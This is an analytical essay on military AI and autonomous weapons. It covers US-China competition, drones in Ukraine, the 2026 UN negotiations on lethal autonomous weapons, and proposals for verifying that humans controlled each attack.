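The evidence of reaction is stronger on the Chinese side. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, Kania writes that American defence leaders adopted the Third Offset Strategy because they worried that China and Russia were catching up in sensors, communications and long-range missiles. The strategy aimed to regain the lead through learning machines, teams of people and machines, and autonomous weapons. Chinese military scholars followed it closely from the start, and Kania argues that it shaped the priority the PLA gave to new technology under Xi Jinping.

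Two events in 2016 added to the alarm in Beijing. In the spring AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat a champion at the board game Go, and a few months later a commentary from the PLA's Joint Staff Department cited the match as proof of AI's promise for command and war-gaming. The United States also took its first steps towards a national AI strategy that year. China published its own plan in July 2017, and in October Xi called for faster "intelligentization" of the armed forces. American concern about China then influenced calls for a national strategy, and the White House launched an AI initiative in February 2019.

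This looks like a security dilemma in which exaggeration plays only a small part. AlphaGo really did win, and the American and Chinese plans were public. If either side overestimated the other, it probably did so by mistaking plans for capabilities. Kania warns that AI makes such errors likely and that they could lead governments to overreact and spend more.

China also had its own reasons to invest in AI. State research on AI goes back to a programme of the late 1980s, the 2017 plan was mostly civilian, and the PLA hoped that software would make up for its commanders' shortcomings. Chinese experts who cited the American lead were often asking for money, like their American counterparts. Kania herself says only that fear of Western AI prompted the government's support "to some extent", and she finds "arms race" an inadequate description of a technology with so many uses.

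No published study seems to have separated the effects of exaggerated and accurate claims. A good test would need a programme that grew after a claim and shrank when the claim proved false. The missile gap is the best-documented case of a claim proving false, and the missile programme kept growing afterwards.

### Learning from Ukraine

Military AI has advanced fastest where armies could see the enemy's weapons for themselves. In Ukraine, both sides are racing to jam enemy drones and to build software that lets their own drones carry on without a pilot, and they have responded more to recovered wreckage than to speeches. Russian claims about combat robots such as the Uran-9 influenced Ukrainian designs much less than the cheap drones that Ukrainians were shooting down and taking apart.

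Other countries have learned from the same war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that smaller wars are likely to speed up military competition in AI among the great powers, because they test weapons, show that they work and spread the knowledge of how to use them. The paper says that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange such knowledge. It bases its conclusion on reasoning rather than measurement, and adds that whether faster competition makes a great-power war more likely depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence.

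Exaggerated reports from the war can also lead a distant army to spend money on the wrong things. Examples include reports that drones have made tanks useless, or that a Russian drone chooses its own targets when a pilot is steering it. But generals can check what drones did to a column of vehicles by finding dated footage from several sources and talking to people who were there. Before the war, they would have had to rely on brochures and on what their government said about the enemy.

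## How have claims about rivals shaped the UN talks on autonomous weapons?

At the UN talks on rules for autonomous weapons, governments seldom accuse one another of building them. In September 2026, when Russian, American and Chinese delegates discussed the next steps for the talks, none of them mentioned a rival's weapons. They spoke about what an autonomous weapon is and how far existing law covers it, and took positions that would allow the weapons their own armies wanted. Claims about rivals may have influenced diplomats' instructions, but simpler causes explain most of what happened in Geneva.

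### Twelve years of talks

The CCW's parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons each year from 2014 to 2016 and then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties also hold a review conference about every five years, where they can agree to add a protocol, a binding set of rules on one kind of weapon. The 2021 conference ended without any step towards a protocol on autonomous weapons. In a press release, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots blamed "a minority of states including the US and Russia" for using the consensus rule to hold up the majority.

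In 2023 the parties told the group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a voluntary code, and the parties deliberately did not specify which. The Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* says this was the group's first three-year mandate. The parties hoped the group would finish before the end of 2025, according to the same document, but it needed until September 2026.

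By September 2025, 42 states, including France and Germany, thought the draft was ready for negotiations. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, Article 36, a British group that campaigns for binding rules, judged it "possible (bordering on likely)" that Russia, the United States or others would veto the move. A General Assembly resolution that year urged the parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The parties' own annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes. Delegates skipped the general debate, adopted their report and set the dates for 2026, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks.

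### What the experts cut in September 2026

The group's final report contained a description of the weapons, a statement that the laws of war apply to them, a requirement for control and human judgment, and measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. A few days after the group adopted the report, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called these agreed elements "a monumental result" at a preparatory meeting, according to an unofficial, software-generated UN transcript.

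Several delegates then listed what the final version had left out. Brazil said that, unlike every earlier version, it did not refer to the need for reliable and predictable weapons whose actions people could trace afterwards. Ireland regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of legal reviews of weapons after modification. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that a person authorise major changes to a weapon's mission or targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross said that bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people had found broad support but were not in the final version.

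The record is vaguer about who was responsible. Austria said that "a few delegations" had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute, without naming them. The American delegate said the group had simply needed more time on some subjects, including the review of modified weapons. Norway, which wanted much stronger rules, also said that some measures had not been ready in time. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, says those two countries gradually weakened the text. He may well be right, since both had resisted binding rules for years, but the September statements do not prove it.

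Even after the cuts, supporters of a treaty thought they had a sufficient basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that 76 states favoured moving to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties.

### The Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. That day, Le Poidevin's *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that both countries looked set to resist a push for binding rules, and Russia blocked the agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributed the disruption to a dispute over the rights of observers, who include the Red Cross and campaign groups.

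Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. At the mid-point, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news site Jurist more cautiously described the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. A state that is open to negotiating has not promised to back the result, so the headline probably overstated the firm support. The campaign had little need to exaggerate, because the lower September count was already a majority of the parties.

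Løvold gives the most detailed account of how the proposal shrank. He writes a newsletter for Lex International, a group that campaigns for stronger international law, and he wanted a treaty.

| When | Wording under discussion | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | The seven states' proposal |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Brackets around every operative part, to mark disagreement |
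| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mainly specifies and codifies existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A plain protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then one with binding and non-binding elements | The presumption of a treaty had gone |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The question of binding force was left for later |
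| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone |

Other accounts confirm the night's outcome. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Jurist, citing the conference's draft final document, reported that the Group of Governmental Experts would work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states would then decide whether to make it binding. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) also reported that the rules could be binding or optional. The account of the closed meeting that led to this outcome comes from Løvold, who marks some of it as hearsay.

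The wording "consider and formulate" had governed the group's work for the previous three years, so the delegations that proposed it on Thursday were offering the majority the same task again. The final 2023 mandate goes a little further, because the group must now produce an instrument and not just elements of one. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, could therefore defend the result as a step forward.

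Talks to "elaborate" an agreement can also produce binding rules, despite the campaigners' disappointment with the word. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and this led to a binding treaty five years later. Similarly, the CCW's parties agreed in 2002 to negotiate "an instrument" on unexploded munitions left behind by wars, and they adopted a binding protocol the next year. But in both cases the governments had accepted that they were writing rules together, which Russia had not accepted in Geneva.

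The word "negotiate" would not have removed any country's veto either, because the two o'clock version also required consensus. Russia could have agreed to negotiate for two years and then blocked the treaty. It is unclear why Russia fought over the word. The head of its delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given him no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, while other delegates suspected a bargaining tactic. Russia may have objected simply because a country that has agreed to negotiate a ban looks worse when it refuses to sign one.

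The evidence against the United States is weaker. Jurist reported that American delegates favoured voluntary norms, and it blamed both the United States and Russia for the outcome. But the objections Løvold describes from the last hours were Russia's, and Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also attributes the block to Russia. American diplomats may have been content to let Russia object, but observers can only infer this.

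### What Russia, the United States and Turkey say

Russia has continued to argue against restrictions on autonomous weapons, but its reasons have changed. In a November 2017 working paper, it called the lack of working samples the main problem in the discussion. If the weapons did not exist, diplomats could hardly know what to forbid. In September 2026 the Russian delegate told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons already offered big advantages, including for compliance with the laws of war. He saw no convincing argument for "preventive" restrictions and said that each state should decide for itself how to keep weapons under human control.

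"Preventive" is an odd word for rules on weapons already in use. Ukrainian officials say a Russian drone that chose its own target had killed three people in Zaporizhzhia two months earlier. The Russian delegate did not mention that case, and Russia's position did not require him to. A government can oppose limits on a weapon at first because nobody has it yet and later because it is useful.

Russia also maintains that existing law is enough. Lawyers can defend this view, because the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians whatever weapon an army uses. The view also spares Russia specific duties, such as testing a drone for predictability, that outsiders might later accuse it of neglecting. Russia has been fairly open about wanting to protect its defence interests. Jurist reported that in November Russia cited an earlier working paper in which it had asked for a balance between humanitarian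 concerns and the defence interests of states.

In September, the American delegate praised the agreed description of autonomous weapons and the paragraphs on human judgment, then asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions each year, and subgroups on legal and technical questions. The delegate also suggested that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law, partly as a confidence-building measure. The delegate never said that the weapons were imaginary or the law complete. The requests could be sincere, since it is hard to decide when a software update needs a new legal review. Granting them would also postpone a treaty while the Pentagon seeks far more money for autonomous warfare.

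Turkey joined the September consensus but immediately said that it accepted the text only as a "technical reference", according to a United Nations transcript. It said that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that a weapon could still act on its own within limits a person had authorised beforehand. Turkey also repeated its long-standing view that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument.

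That position suits the maker of the Kargu-2, although Turkey did not mention the drone. Under Turkey's reading of the text, the drone could find and attack a target if a person had set the search area and the kind of target. Turkey's diplomats have thus declined to accept a rule requiring the human control that Ismail Demir described as Turkish practice when he denied the reports about Libya.

The argument that rivals would cheat is common in Washington but rarely appears on the record in Geneva. In 2021 the American national commission on AI opposed a global ban partly because it expected Russia and China to break their promises. Singapore's delegate came closest to this argument at the September meeting, saying, without accusing any country, that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable autonomous weapons stayed outside it. South Korea also wanted all the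 major states involved, and India asked others to recognise that countries face different security realities. These claims are about what rivals might do, so they can persuade without exaggerating the weapons rivals have now.

### China's narrow definition

China can support a ban more readily than Russia can because China's version would ban so little. Its April 2018 working paper listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon, and a weapon must have all five to count as one.

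| Feature | What China means by it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A payload and means sufficient to kill | Weapons that can only damage equipment or disable people |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | A drone whose operator approves the target or supervises part of the flight |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started | Any weapon with a working cancel button |
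| Indiscriminate effect | The weapon kills regardless of conditions, situations and targets | A drone that looks only for tanks, or only for soldiers |
| Evolution | The weapon learns from its surroundings and develops beyond what people expect | Any drone whose software stays the same during its mission |

Few, if any, known weapons would meet China's definition. STM says the operator of a Kargu-2 can cancel an attack, so the drone fails the third test even in autonomous mode. The Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia come closer, because they had no radio link, so nobody could have called them back. But Ukraine says their code listed the kinds of object to attack, which makes them selective in China's sense, and nothing suggests that they learned in flight. China's own swarm of 200 drones would presumably fall outside the definition as long as its operator could recall it.

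China would give up almost nothing by agreeing to ban autonomous weapons as it defines them, because armies have little use for a weapon that they cannot stop and that attacks anything it meets. In 2018 campaigners said that China was willing to ban the use of autonomous weapons but not their development, according to PTV News' *Call growing for treaty to ban killer robots*. Under that offer, an army could still develop even the few weapons that met China's definition.

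China's narrow definition of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons can be defended, because the great powers might accept a narrow ban and the CCW has adopted one before. Its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and leaves armies free to use lasers for aiming and measuring distance. In 2022 China added a second class of "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which people must always control and be able to suspend at any time. Some weapons fall into neither class. For example, a drone without a radio link that hunts only for vehicles is not unacceptable by the five tests, but it is not under human control either.

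The draft that the CCW Group of Governmental Experts had reached by December 2025 was much broader than China's five-feature definition. It covered any weapon that picks and attacks its own targets, even one that could be used only to destroy objects or cause injury. China joined the consensus on the final report, which also describes these weapons, and praised the chair for it. China gave up little by doing so because, as Turkey pointed out, the description does not prejudge what states may agree later. China can still argue that a future ban should cover only weapons that meet its own definition.

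Other countries besides China also want a narrower subject for the talks. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States among the delegations that insisted on keeping the word "lethal". Russia and Ukraine took the same position even though they were at war with each other.

### What campaigners gain from "already in use"

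The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots first asked for a ban on weapons that armies did not yet have, and now argues that armies have them. In its briefing for the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) cites autonomous weapons "reaching the battlefield" as a reason to accept nothing less than negotiations. Human Rights Watch referred to "growing reports" of their deployment, and Ireland's delegate said in September that armies were increasingly using them.

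The claim counters the objection that rules would be premature, and it makes delay look dangerous. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reported campaigners warning that the world was approaching an "Oppenheimer moment", a reference to the physicist who led the team that built the atomic bomb. But the claim also has a drawback, since an army will defend a weapon it has seen work.

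The basic claim is fair on the evidence from Ukraine. Activists told the Associated Press that independently striking drones had appeared in a few instances and had not spread widely, which roughly matches the wreckage and testimony. Some statements went further. After the conference, Nicole van Rooijen, the campaign's director, said that armies were deploying "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle". Armies do use AI in targeting, through software such as Maven, but that software is not an autonomous weapon. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, another group that wants a treaty, said that "these weapons enable atrocities", which is harder to show from the few known cases.

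The 2021 report on Libya was more useful to campaigners than a news story because it carried the UN's name. A government that opposes a treaty can easily dismiss the story of a "rogue" drone relayed by Upstate Drone Action. The UN's disarmament institute is harder to dismiss because it called for action on autonomous weapons while admitting that the Libyan case was unproven. That position is consistent, since a rule can be worth having before anyone proves that a weapon has broken it.

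### Did any claim change an outcome?

The Libyan story is the best available test of whether a widely believed report of autonomous killing could move the talks. It reached newspapers around the world in May and June 2021, and the CCW held its Sixth Review Conference that December. The conference agreed on no step towards new law. The story may have won over some governments, but it did not persuade those that could block an agreement.

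Better evidence did not move the talks forward either. Ukrainian officials described the code of the Zaporizhzhia drones in the summer of 2026, and within weeks the experts at the talks had dropped predictability and traceability from their text. In November Russia, which the officials had accused, refused even to negotiate. Meanwhile, support for negotiations had grown, and reports from Ukraine may have helped. But governments had other reasons to state their positions, because the group's mandate was running out and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as his deadline for starting negotiations.

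The US position in the Geneva talks did not soften when American warnings about China did. The United States resisted binding rules in 2021, when its officials treated China as the main adversary, and still preferred voluntary ones in 2026, when they spoke of China more gently. If alarm about China had been driving the policy, the US might have become more open to binding rules. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because the Pentagon could have continued to fear China's military while its leaders chose milder words.

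Claims about rivals may also influence the talks in private. A diplomat has no reason to announce that his army fears falling behind, and his government's instructions are secret. The commission's remark about empty promises shows that some influential Americans did reason this way. But the worry that Russia or China would ignore a ban does not depend on inflated estimates of their drones. It would be just as strong, perhaps stronger, if both were known to be behind and eager to catch up.

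Governments' desire to keep autonomous weapons explains more about their positions in the UN talks than their claims about rivals do. Russia said at the talks that these weapons have advantages, and it is using drones with target-recognition software in Ukraine. The Associated Press described Russia and the United States as wanting fewer limits on developing them. That is a journalist's judgment, but it fits what both governments buy.

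The consensus rule allowed a minority to block a negotiating mandate, though it does not explain why they wanted to. According to Løvold, a clear majority backed the seven states' proposal early in the week, so a vote would probably have produced a mandate. In a report written after the failure of 2021, Human Rights Watch identified three other weaknesses of the CCW: it lacked a common purpose, it set no deadlines, and the participation of outsiders was under threat. The new mandate does at least have an end date.

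Distrust over the war in Ukraine probably made the meetings more bitter, but Russia's position predates the full-scale invasion. By the campaigners' account, it favoured a non-binding text in 2018, and it helped stop the 2021 conference two months before the invasion. Fear of Russia has not made its neighbours refuse talks. Norway, which borders Russia, worked with Brazil and Ireland on a statement for 47 states calling for negotiations. Its government apparently saw no contradiction between fearing Russia and wanting rules for autonomous weapons, much like the Americans who expressed both views in surveys.

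The majority has a way round the veto. Under Article 8 of the convention, as Stop Killer Robots explains, any state can propose a new protocol, and the secretary-general must convene a conference if a majority of the parties, 65 or more, agree. Panama suggested in September that the parties explore this. The 70 parties that then favoured negotiations would be enough if all of them were willing to proceed without the great powers, but some probably are not. South Africa, which also wants a negotiating mandate, warned against moving the work outside the convention's framework. Russia and the United States could also stay away from the conference or refuse to sign, leaving the supporters with a treaty that did not bind the armies they were most worried about.

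## Could verification replace claims with evidence?

Verification means checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. For autonomous weapons, it could replace some claims with evidence, but mostly after an attack. Nobody has a reliable way to show in advance that a drone cannot choose its own targets. An army could keep sealed records that later help show that a person chose a particular target, but it would have to let outsiders see things that armies usually hide.

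### Why rivals refuse inspectors

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states keep buying weapons when an agreed limit would save both sides money. They think the usual answer, that each side fears the other would cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state can let inspectors in. With enough access, inspectors would catch cheating quickly, so neither side would have to trust the other.

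Inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to exploit what it learned than to keep the agreement. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two sides go on arming.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open yard where spies could see it. They never agreed on limits for aircraft, since a factory making airliners could switch to bombers and only intrusive inspections would have detected the switch.

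In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible after American negotiators instead proposed access to only one factory, with a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

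An inspector of autonomous weapons would have to determine whether software or a person chose the target. Examining the software could answer part of that question, but it would also show an enemy how to fool the drone. Combat records would reveal how far the cameras see and how well the crews work. The missile sensor isolated the one fact inspectors needed, but no sensor at a factory gate could do that for autonomous weapons.

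### Drones in the "dead zone"

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that how hard a technology is to limit depends on how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armies and the economy use it. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and each visit exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widespread.

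They sorted 24 weapon technologies on this basis and called the group with both problems a dead zone. It includes drones since 2006, cyber weapons and recent space technology, and governments have reached almost no agreements on these. During talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, for example, Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans said the shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way to let Moscow check.

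Autonomous weapons pose a slightly different problem, because inspectors would usually have to distinguish between two modes of the same military drone rather than between military and civilian drones.

Vaynman and Volpe expect technology to prevent limits on military AI even if governments come to agree on their interests. That may be too strong. Their finding rests on few cases, and armies that found drones useful may never have wanted limits. A technology can also leave the dead zone or stay out of it. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze partly because the Soviets used the same rockets to launch satellites and carry warheads. By the early 1970s missiles sat in silos while space rockets still used open pads, and the two sides could limit missiles without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for this, while Vaynman and Volpe stress that the rockets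 had come to look different. If the second explanation is right, governments could make autonomous weapons easier to limit by building piloted drones that look different from them.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments focus on how armies behave instead of what they own. Other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done, but no government would have to open its drone factories to foreign inspectors.

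### What inspectors and analysts could look at

| Measure | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting hardware | That a drone has no processor able to recognise targets, or no radio to receive orders | The mode of a drone that has both |
| Checking software | That a drone runs the program its owner declared | How the program behaves in battle, and whether the owner replaces it afterwards |
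| Shared testing standards | How often each side's weapons fail under the same jamming and decoys | Whether the owner reported every test |
| Notified exercises with observers | How many drones and operators take part | Which decisions the software makes |
| Analysis of wreckage and purchase records | Parts, suppliers and sometimes code | Secret programmes, and usually the mode in use |

A ban on every armed drone would be the easiest to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, would have preferred one but thinks it is too late, since about 40 countries have armed drones. Matthew Mittelsteadt's 2021 CSET paper on AI verification focuses on whether a system contains AI and which functions the AI could command. This could help with drones that run recognition software on a separate processor,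 because an inspector could check that the processor has no connection to the trigger, but cheap drones often use one small computer for everything.

Inspectors could read the software, but Altmann expects armies to reject this as far too intrusive. Even if armies allowed it, they could upload a different version after the inspectors left. Inspectors could partly address both problems by comparing a digital fingerprint of the installed program with one the army had declared, without reading the code. A match would show only that the two programs were the same on that day.

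Research on verifying agreements about the largest AI models offers limited help. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six approaches for projects that use thousands of advanced chips, including whistleblower programmes and security features built into the chips. Those chips sit in data centres that inspectors could visit, whereas the Russian V2U drone carries a single small computing module.

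Shared testing standards would fill the gap in evidence at stage four, where most public claims about military AI fail. If two armies used the same format to report the number of attempts, the strength of the jamming and the failures, a missing figure would at least be visible. But neither army could easily tell whether the other had left out its worst tests. The Pentagon has also just stopped publishing its independent testing office's reports.

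European agreements offer models for verifying military exercises. Altmann cites the Vienna Document, under which European states, Russia, the United States and Canada exchange data on their forces and accept observers. He suggests adding the size of each remotely controlled weapon to the data, and would rather have an international body send the observers than have rivals inspect each other. Observers who counted 200 drones and one operator would learn a lot about how closely that person could supervise each attack, but not what the software decided.

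Large tests may also be hard to hide. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, argued that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive trials with the software in control, which other states would probably notice. Their *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* also proposes routine inspections of the places where armies develop, test and store such weapons. This reasoning applies better to expensive aircraft than to plywood drones. By Ukraine's account, Russia tested its autonomous Molniya drones in attacks on a Ukrainian city.

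Analysts can examine wreckage and purchase records without the rival's consent, which is how the evidence on the V2U and on the PLA's purchases was gathered. Such evidence has two weaknesses as a basis for an agreement. First, wreckage appears only after someone has used the weapon, and the army that collects it is usually the user's enemy, which has reasons to withhold or distort what it finds. A neutral laboratory could help if that army handed the wreck over. Second, a state can stop publishing its purchase requests once it knows that foreigners read them, and the Chinese requests that CSET studied are no longer online.

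### One strike, and what its record could prove

Since nobody can rule out an autonomous mode in advance, Gubrud and Altmann propose using a standard technique to check afterwards that a person controlled each attack. Both work with the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, so they have an interest in showing that a ban can be checked.

Suppose a drone fires a missile at a truck near a village. The truck turns out to have carried farm workers, and their government says the drone chose the target by itself. Under the scheme the attack would leave this trail:

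1. The control station records what the operator sees, the commands, a video of the operator's hands, and codes from physical keys that identify the operator and the commander.
2. The operator orders the attack at 10:42:07. A program turns that part of the record into a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the video.
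3. A device at the console stores the hash and the time. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because its design is public.
4. A second glass box, on the drone, records that the missile left at 10:42:09. The console sends its hash and time to the drone immediately after the attack, and the drone's box stores them too.
5. The army keeps the full recording. Inspectors from an international body regularly collect only the hashes and times.
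6. Some months later, when the recording no longer has much military value, the inspectors ask for it, compute the hash again and compare.

If the hashes match, the army has not changed the recording since the attack. The times show that the order came before the missile left, and the copy on the drone shows that the drone was in contact with that console. If the recording also shows the truck on the screen and a hand giving the command, the accusation that no person was involved becomes very weak. An honest army would therefore benefit from keeping such records. If the operators of the Kargu-2s in Libya had kept them, Turkey could have offered evidence as well as a denial.

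But the match would not prove that the army made an honest recording. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command, since a soldier can lend someone else a key. The operator may also have spent only one second approving a target that the software had picked out. The recording would show how long the operator took, but the governments would have to decide whether that counts as human control. Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to judge targets without relying on machine recognition, but armies already using software such as Maven would probably refuse.

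A state could cheat, for example, by connecting a program to the console and letting it give the orders while a soldier's hands rested on the controls. Altmann suggests watching for reactions faster than a person could manage, or for a swarm that splits into more groups than its operators could direct. The state could hide its fast reactions by adding a delay before each attack, but it would lose some of the speed that made autonomy attractive.

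A government could also claim that shelling had destroyed an awkward recording. Random checks make this harder to do repeatedly. If one in ten recordings were false or missing and inspectors asked for 20 at random, they would have an 88 percent chance of asking for at least one bad one, though they might not recognise a good forgery.

The simplest way to evade the scheme is to use a drone without a glass box. The attack would leave no hash on the list, so random checks would never find it. Someone would have to notice a crater or wreck that matched nothing on the list, so the scheme would still depend on witnesses, footage and wreckage.

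Loitering munitions pose another problem because they destroy themselves, along with their records. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station just before impact, which requires a working radio link. But armies most want drones to act alone when the enemy has jammed that link, so an army could blame any gap in its records on jamming, often truthfully. The drones that Ukraine recovered in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so they could not have sent this data. Under a treaty that required such records, a wreck without an antenna would be evidence of a violation, unless a person had chosen the exact target before launch.

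Gubrud and Altmann say that anyone who stole the database of hashes would get only gibberish. But the timestamps stored beside the hashes would show when and how often each console had ordered attacks, which an enemy might find useful even months later.

Altmann expects the scheme to be cheap, since armies already record remote attacks, but writes that someone still has to build and test it and study how states could cheat. In 2024 he also thought a ban could come before armies depended on autonomous weapons, but it may now be too late for that. Records of attacks are one way to provide traceability, which the experts at the UN talks dropped from their text in September 2026. The new mandate would allow governments to restore it.

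### How exaggeration gets in the way

A common objection to arms control is that hostile governments will cheat whatever they sign. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that meaningful arms control agreements in general are impossible because America wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to overturn it. His publisher, the American think tank National Institute for Public Policy, returned to the argument in August 2026 and added that Washington is slow to act even on violations it knows about (NIPP, 2026).

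Coe and Vaynman's reasoning implies that a rival's strong temptation to cheat is a reason to inspect it more closely, and inspection does not require the rival to be friendly. But a government that exaggerates this temptation may demand more access than the rival can safely give.

A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how. Suppose a secret programme costs a state 1 and has a one-in-five chance of producing the weapon before anyone can react. The weapon would be worth 25 more to the state than being caught and punished, so the expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 25 − 1 = 4. Keeping the agreement is worth 10. The state loses that 10 if the weapon appears, or if inspectors discover the programme first. If p is the chance that they discover a programme that has not yet succeeded, cheating does not pay as long as

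10 × (0.2 + 0.8 × p) ≥ 4, which requires p to be at least 0.25.

Now suppose the inspecting government thinks the weapon would be worth 50. It calculates a gain of 9 and insists on inspections with p of at least 0.875. If the most the other state can safely allow is 0.5, the two will fail to reach an agreement that both would have kept.

The numbers don't include the chance that nobody responds to a discovery. That is the strongest part of NIPP's case, because inspectors can't deter anyone if their government overlooks what they find.

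False accusations do damage too. In Coe and Vaynman's main model, inspectors may miss cheating but never see cheating that is not there. Coe and Vaynman note that a modest rate of false alarms would change little, but that agreements become harder to sustain as the rate rises, because a state may be punished even though it complied. A government that expects foreign media to call its drones killer robots even if humans pilot them has less to gain from keeping them piloted.

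Bluffing gives a state a different reason to keep inspectors out. Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, but by the early 1930s British stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The Admiralty warned that this was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know about it. Britain resisted the inspections that France wanted, partly because they would have shown France that the promise was worth little. A government that has shown a drone swarm on television but cannot make it work under jamming would be in a similar position. A company that sells drones with an autonomous mode might not welcome records showing that pilots did all the work.

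But refusing inspectors proves neither a bluff nor hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, say that Saddam Hussein resisted inspections mainly because he feared for his own safety. They reject the explanation he gave the FBI, that he feared Iran. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded him, the inspectors wanted to see his palaces, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while Washington was trying to overthrow him. In recordings of his meetings, his officials discuss whether the inspectors' requests endangered the regime. These recordings are better evidence than what he told his captors, though he may have had both fears.

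Inspections may also speed up a race between two rivals by accurately showing that they are nearly level. In most of the cases here, though, governments know far too little about their rivals for that to be the main worry.

### A promise that nobody can check

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without human involvement.

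The first promise covers every decision that AI makes in war, while the other two would allow a drone to pick out and attack a truck by itself, provided that a person had launched the wider operation. Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, so nobody can look up which version the leaders meant. Catherine Thorbecke reported that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

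The two governments might interpret even an agreed sentence differently, because China's narrow definition of autonomous weapons excludes any that a person can switch off, as Breaking Defense has noted. A Chinese general could consider a soldier who can recall a swarm to be "involved", even if the soldier never looks at a target. An American commander who approves a list of targets from Maven could also claim to be involved. Both could sincerely report that they were keeping the promise, and neither could show that the other was breaking it.

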